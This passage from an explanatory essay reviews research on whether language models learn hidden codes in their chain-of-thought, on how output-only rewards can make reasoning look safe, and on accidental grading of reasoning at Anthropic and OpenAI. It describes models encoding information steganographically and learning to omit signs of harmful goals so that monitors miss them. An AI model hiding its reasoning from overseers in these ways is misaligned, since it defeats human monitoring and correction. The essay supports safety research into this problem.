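bits on average, compared with 1 bit for an even choice.

A model that had learned such a code could, in principle, store working results in text that reads as perfectly ordinary reasoning.

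For training to produce the code, however, the model has to learn both to write it and to read it. Writing "bill" for a large total earns no reward until a later step reads it that way, and training doesn't favor that reading until the earlier step writes it. No gradient passes between the two steps, so reinforcement learning would have to find both halves more or less by chance.

Text can carry a hidden signal more easily when the signal builds on what the wording ordinarily suggests. In the loan summaries of Farquhar and colleagues, a gloomier tone signalled the applicant's nationality, and gloomy wording already suggests a bad risk. But the researchers designed the task so that nationality was worth signalling, so the result doesn't show how often such codes arise in normal training.

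### Rewriting Claude's reasoning

The most direct evidence on normal training comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, which examined whether reinforcement learning had taught an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to store information in features such as bullet points or numbered lists.

The researchers collected 10,000 chains of thought in which the model had solved a mathematics problem correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite them. They then trained one copy of the base model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its reinforcement learning) on the original chains and another on the rewritten ones. If the originals relied on a code in the wording, the copy trained on the rewritten chains should have learned less.

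The two copies performed almost equally well on a standard mathematics test. Copies trained to give no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. The reasoning text therefore helped, and rewriting it removed almost none of the benefit.

The result depends on how much of any hidden code the rewriting destroyed. The researchers sampled the new wording at random and gave the rewriter rules for standardising it, but some patterns could have survived. If the rewriting broke only a fifth of the links between wording and hidden content, and performance falls in proportion, the code's true contribution would be five times the measured difference, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so a code of that size would be worth knowing about but couldn't account for most of the gain.

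Two further checks were less clear. In one, the rewriter worked on the chains in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, and performance was worse, especially for small base models. In the other, researchers randomly deleted words from the chains. Deleting 5% of the words hurt performance slightly and deleting 20% hurt it much more, but performance dropped about as much with the rewritten chains as with the originals. If the originals contained a fragile code, the drop should have been larger for them. Anthropic calls this evidence ambiguous because base models struggle to imitate damaged text anyway.

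The study covers one early version of one model working on mathematics. A model is perhaps least likely to use a code in mathematical working, because it can write down any intermediate number it needs.

### When rewriting changes more than the wording

A reader commenting on the forum version of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* suggested a stronger test, in which another model would rewrite each passage as Claude produced it, so that Claude read only the rewritten text. Anthropic had tried this informally and found that just asking Claude to divide its thoughts into blocks, without any rewriting, lowered its accuracy by 7%.

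von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied such disturbances more systematically. They interrupted the reasoning of nine open-weight models at five different points, on problems that all the models could solve. They changed the text in one of seven ways and let each model continue eight times. The changes included inserting a false fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and random characters.

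The models usually recovered from changes to their reasoning. On the mathematics problems, paraphrasing the reasoning so far lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it looked like the most harmless change. Taken alone, this looks like evidence of a hidden code.

von Recum and colleagues found a more ordinary explanation. Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, let me check that", and the rewriter had smoothed most of these away. Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning but only 6.8% of the rewritten ones. The models then carried on in the same confident style, with doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Several of them also stopped reasoning much sooner, after an early rewrite often about 60% sooner. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an early rewrite raised the share of problems solved in most attempts by 3 percentage points. A single word could not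 have restored a lost code.

Anthropic's published examples show a related distortion. In one, Claude had correctly worked out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then wrote "Actually, hang on" and checked its work. The rewriter turned this into "This is wrong". If such changes had any effect, they probably made the rewritten chains worse to learn from, so it is more impressive that the copy trained on them did so well.

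Giving the text to a different model avoids some of these problems, because a private code should be useless to a model that never learned it. Von Recum and colleagues did this for another purpose, interrupting models 30% of the way through their reasoning and having the same model or a different one continue. QwQ-32B solved 99.3% of problems when it continued its own reasoning and 97.1% when it continued a much smaller model's. The smaller model solved 65.3% when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. These results show no sign of a private code, but the test is weak because QwQ-32B could have solved these problems without reading the earlier text.

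*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) changed a single step in a model's chain of thought and measured how much the model's internal states shifted at later steps. Deleting the step or replacing it with filler generally shifted them more than paraphrasing it did, as one would expect if the network mostly uses a step's meaning. The final answer was less informative, because chains of thought are so repetitive that the model could often recover from losing an important step.

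A fall in accuracy after rewriting is therefore a reason to look further. A good control would keep every expression of doubt and the usual layout, and change only wording that doesn't affect the meaning.

### Text that nobody can follow

Anthropic's study also says that all chains of thought visible at the time looked much like human reasoning, apart from occasional switches between languages. Some later examples are harder to read. In one from an OpenAI model, most words such as "the" and "is" are missing, though a programmer can follow the remaining fragments with some effort.

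*Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties during reinforcement learning as one likely cause. If each token slightly reduces the reward, a model will first drop the tokens that help it least.

A strange word in such a text could be shorthand, noise or part of a private code. A researcher can test which it is by deleting the word and, in a second run, replacing it with a plain statement of what it seems to mean. If deleting it makes no difference, the word is probably noise, though the model may also have the same information elsewhere. If deleting it lowers performance and the plain statement restores it, the word was shorthand. If only the original word works, it is most likely part of a code, though the model may just perform worse with an unfamiliar style.

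Illegible text in a chain of thought may well be noise. When von Recum and colleagues inserted random characters into a step until they made up a third of it, most models got past the unreadable step and still reached the right answer. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the illegible text before it contributed to the answer. Such text is still a problem for oversight, because a monitor can't tell whether the part it fails to understand matters.

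### How rewards reach text that nobody grades

Developers who want readable reasoning often show the grader only the final output, hoping to avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) identifies two ways the pressure still reaches it.

The same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its output look safe may generalise and start making its reasoning look safe too.

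The second mechanism works through credit. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so reasoning that looks safe may make a safe output more likely. Suppose that a model writes frank reasoning half the time and bland reasoning half the time, and that 80% of outputs after frank reasoning get a reward of 1, compared with 95% after bland reasoning. The average reward is 0.875. By the same formula as for tokens A and B earlier, the gradient on the score for bland reasoning is

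$$0.5\times(0.95-0.875)=0.0375$$

This is positive, so frank reasoning becomes rarer, although the grader never saw any of it.

The paper introduces a mitigation for each mechanism and reports better combinations of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Judging from the mechanisms, separate weights for reasoning and output would block the first, and applying the output's reward only to the output's tokens would block the second. But a reward that isn't applied to the reasoning can't teach the model to reason better, so a developer would want to restrict only the part of the reward that concerns how the output looks.

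Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, suspects that something like the first mechanism already affects Anthropic's models. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), he guesses that these models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to training on outputs, because the models don't distinguish strongly between the chain of thought and the output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output. He thinks this mostly affects what a model tends to write down, and does little to help it do hard reasoning without writing it down.

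### Grading by accident

Training sometimes exposes the reasoning to graders by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that an error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had affected far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes.

Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected under 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. A better way to find rare faults is an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in many recorded episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

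OpenAI built a system to detect such errors, ran it on past training, and in 2026 disclosed what it had found. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the training trajectories. OpenAI concluded that this probably hadn't done substantial harm, for reasons that an outside reviewer sets out in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*:

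- Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores.
- A general score for monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found the score unaffected.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought, nearly always on more samples than the accident had involved. The properties it examined did not change substantially.

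The reviewer mostly agrees, and says that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. What remains is a matter of scale. OpenAI's comparison could not exclude a grader that changed its score in 1% of cases because of the reasoning. If the whole training run involved ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's rough guess, up to

$$0.01\times0.015\times10^{13}=1.5\times10^{9}$$

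tokens of training could have been affected. That may be more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject use in total.

A general monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand affected trajectories and lost reward only in those. It could learn to leave out those remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before. The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed signs of this kind. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do actual damage. Developers would mainly have lost early evidence that something was wrong with the model.

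The reviewer also warns against focusing on such accidents. Pressure from rewards on outputs and training on text from earlier models that already reasoned less candidly could each matter more than briefly showing a grader 1.5% of the trajectories.

### Does a narrower channel invite a denser code?

If training uses whatever capacity a channel has, a designer might try to reduce that capacity. The objection is that the network will then pack more information into each symbol, making the symbols harder to read.

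Concept models give the objection some support. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three numbers, the scores leaked more information when one concept had no slot of its own. A score could predict the other concepts with an AUC somewhat above 0.6 when all three had slots, but when one slot was missing, the remaining two scores each predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

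Hard concepts reduce each score to yes or no, which makes the channel much narrower. Havasi and colleagues found, however, that models using them lost accuracy without developing a denser code. They had trained the two halves separately on the true concepts, so training never adjusted the sender to improve the receiver's accuracy. A narrow channel leads to a denser code only if training can reward the code and the channel still has room for it.

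A limit on the length of a chain of thought leaves a great deal of room for coded information. For example, the multiplication step "write down 1 and carry 2" conveys two digits, or $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits. A single token can carry more than twice that, so one token could replace the whole phrase. Halving the length of the text therefore wouldn't come close to preventing a code, but it would favor shorthand over plain English, because shorthand uses fewer tokens.

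Shorter text also leaves fewer ways to hide information. A model that has to write only "42" can't send a signal by choosing between "So" and "Thus". Length penalties are therefore more likely to produce odd-looking text than ordinary prose with a second meaning, and a monitor will at least detect that it can't follow the text. Developers who need short chains of thought could raise the penalty gradually, repeat the rewriting test at each level, and stop when a plain English version no longer works as well as the model's own words.
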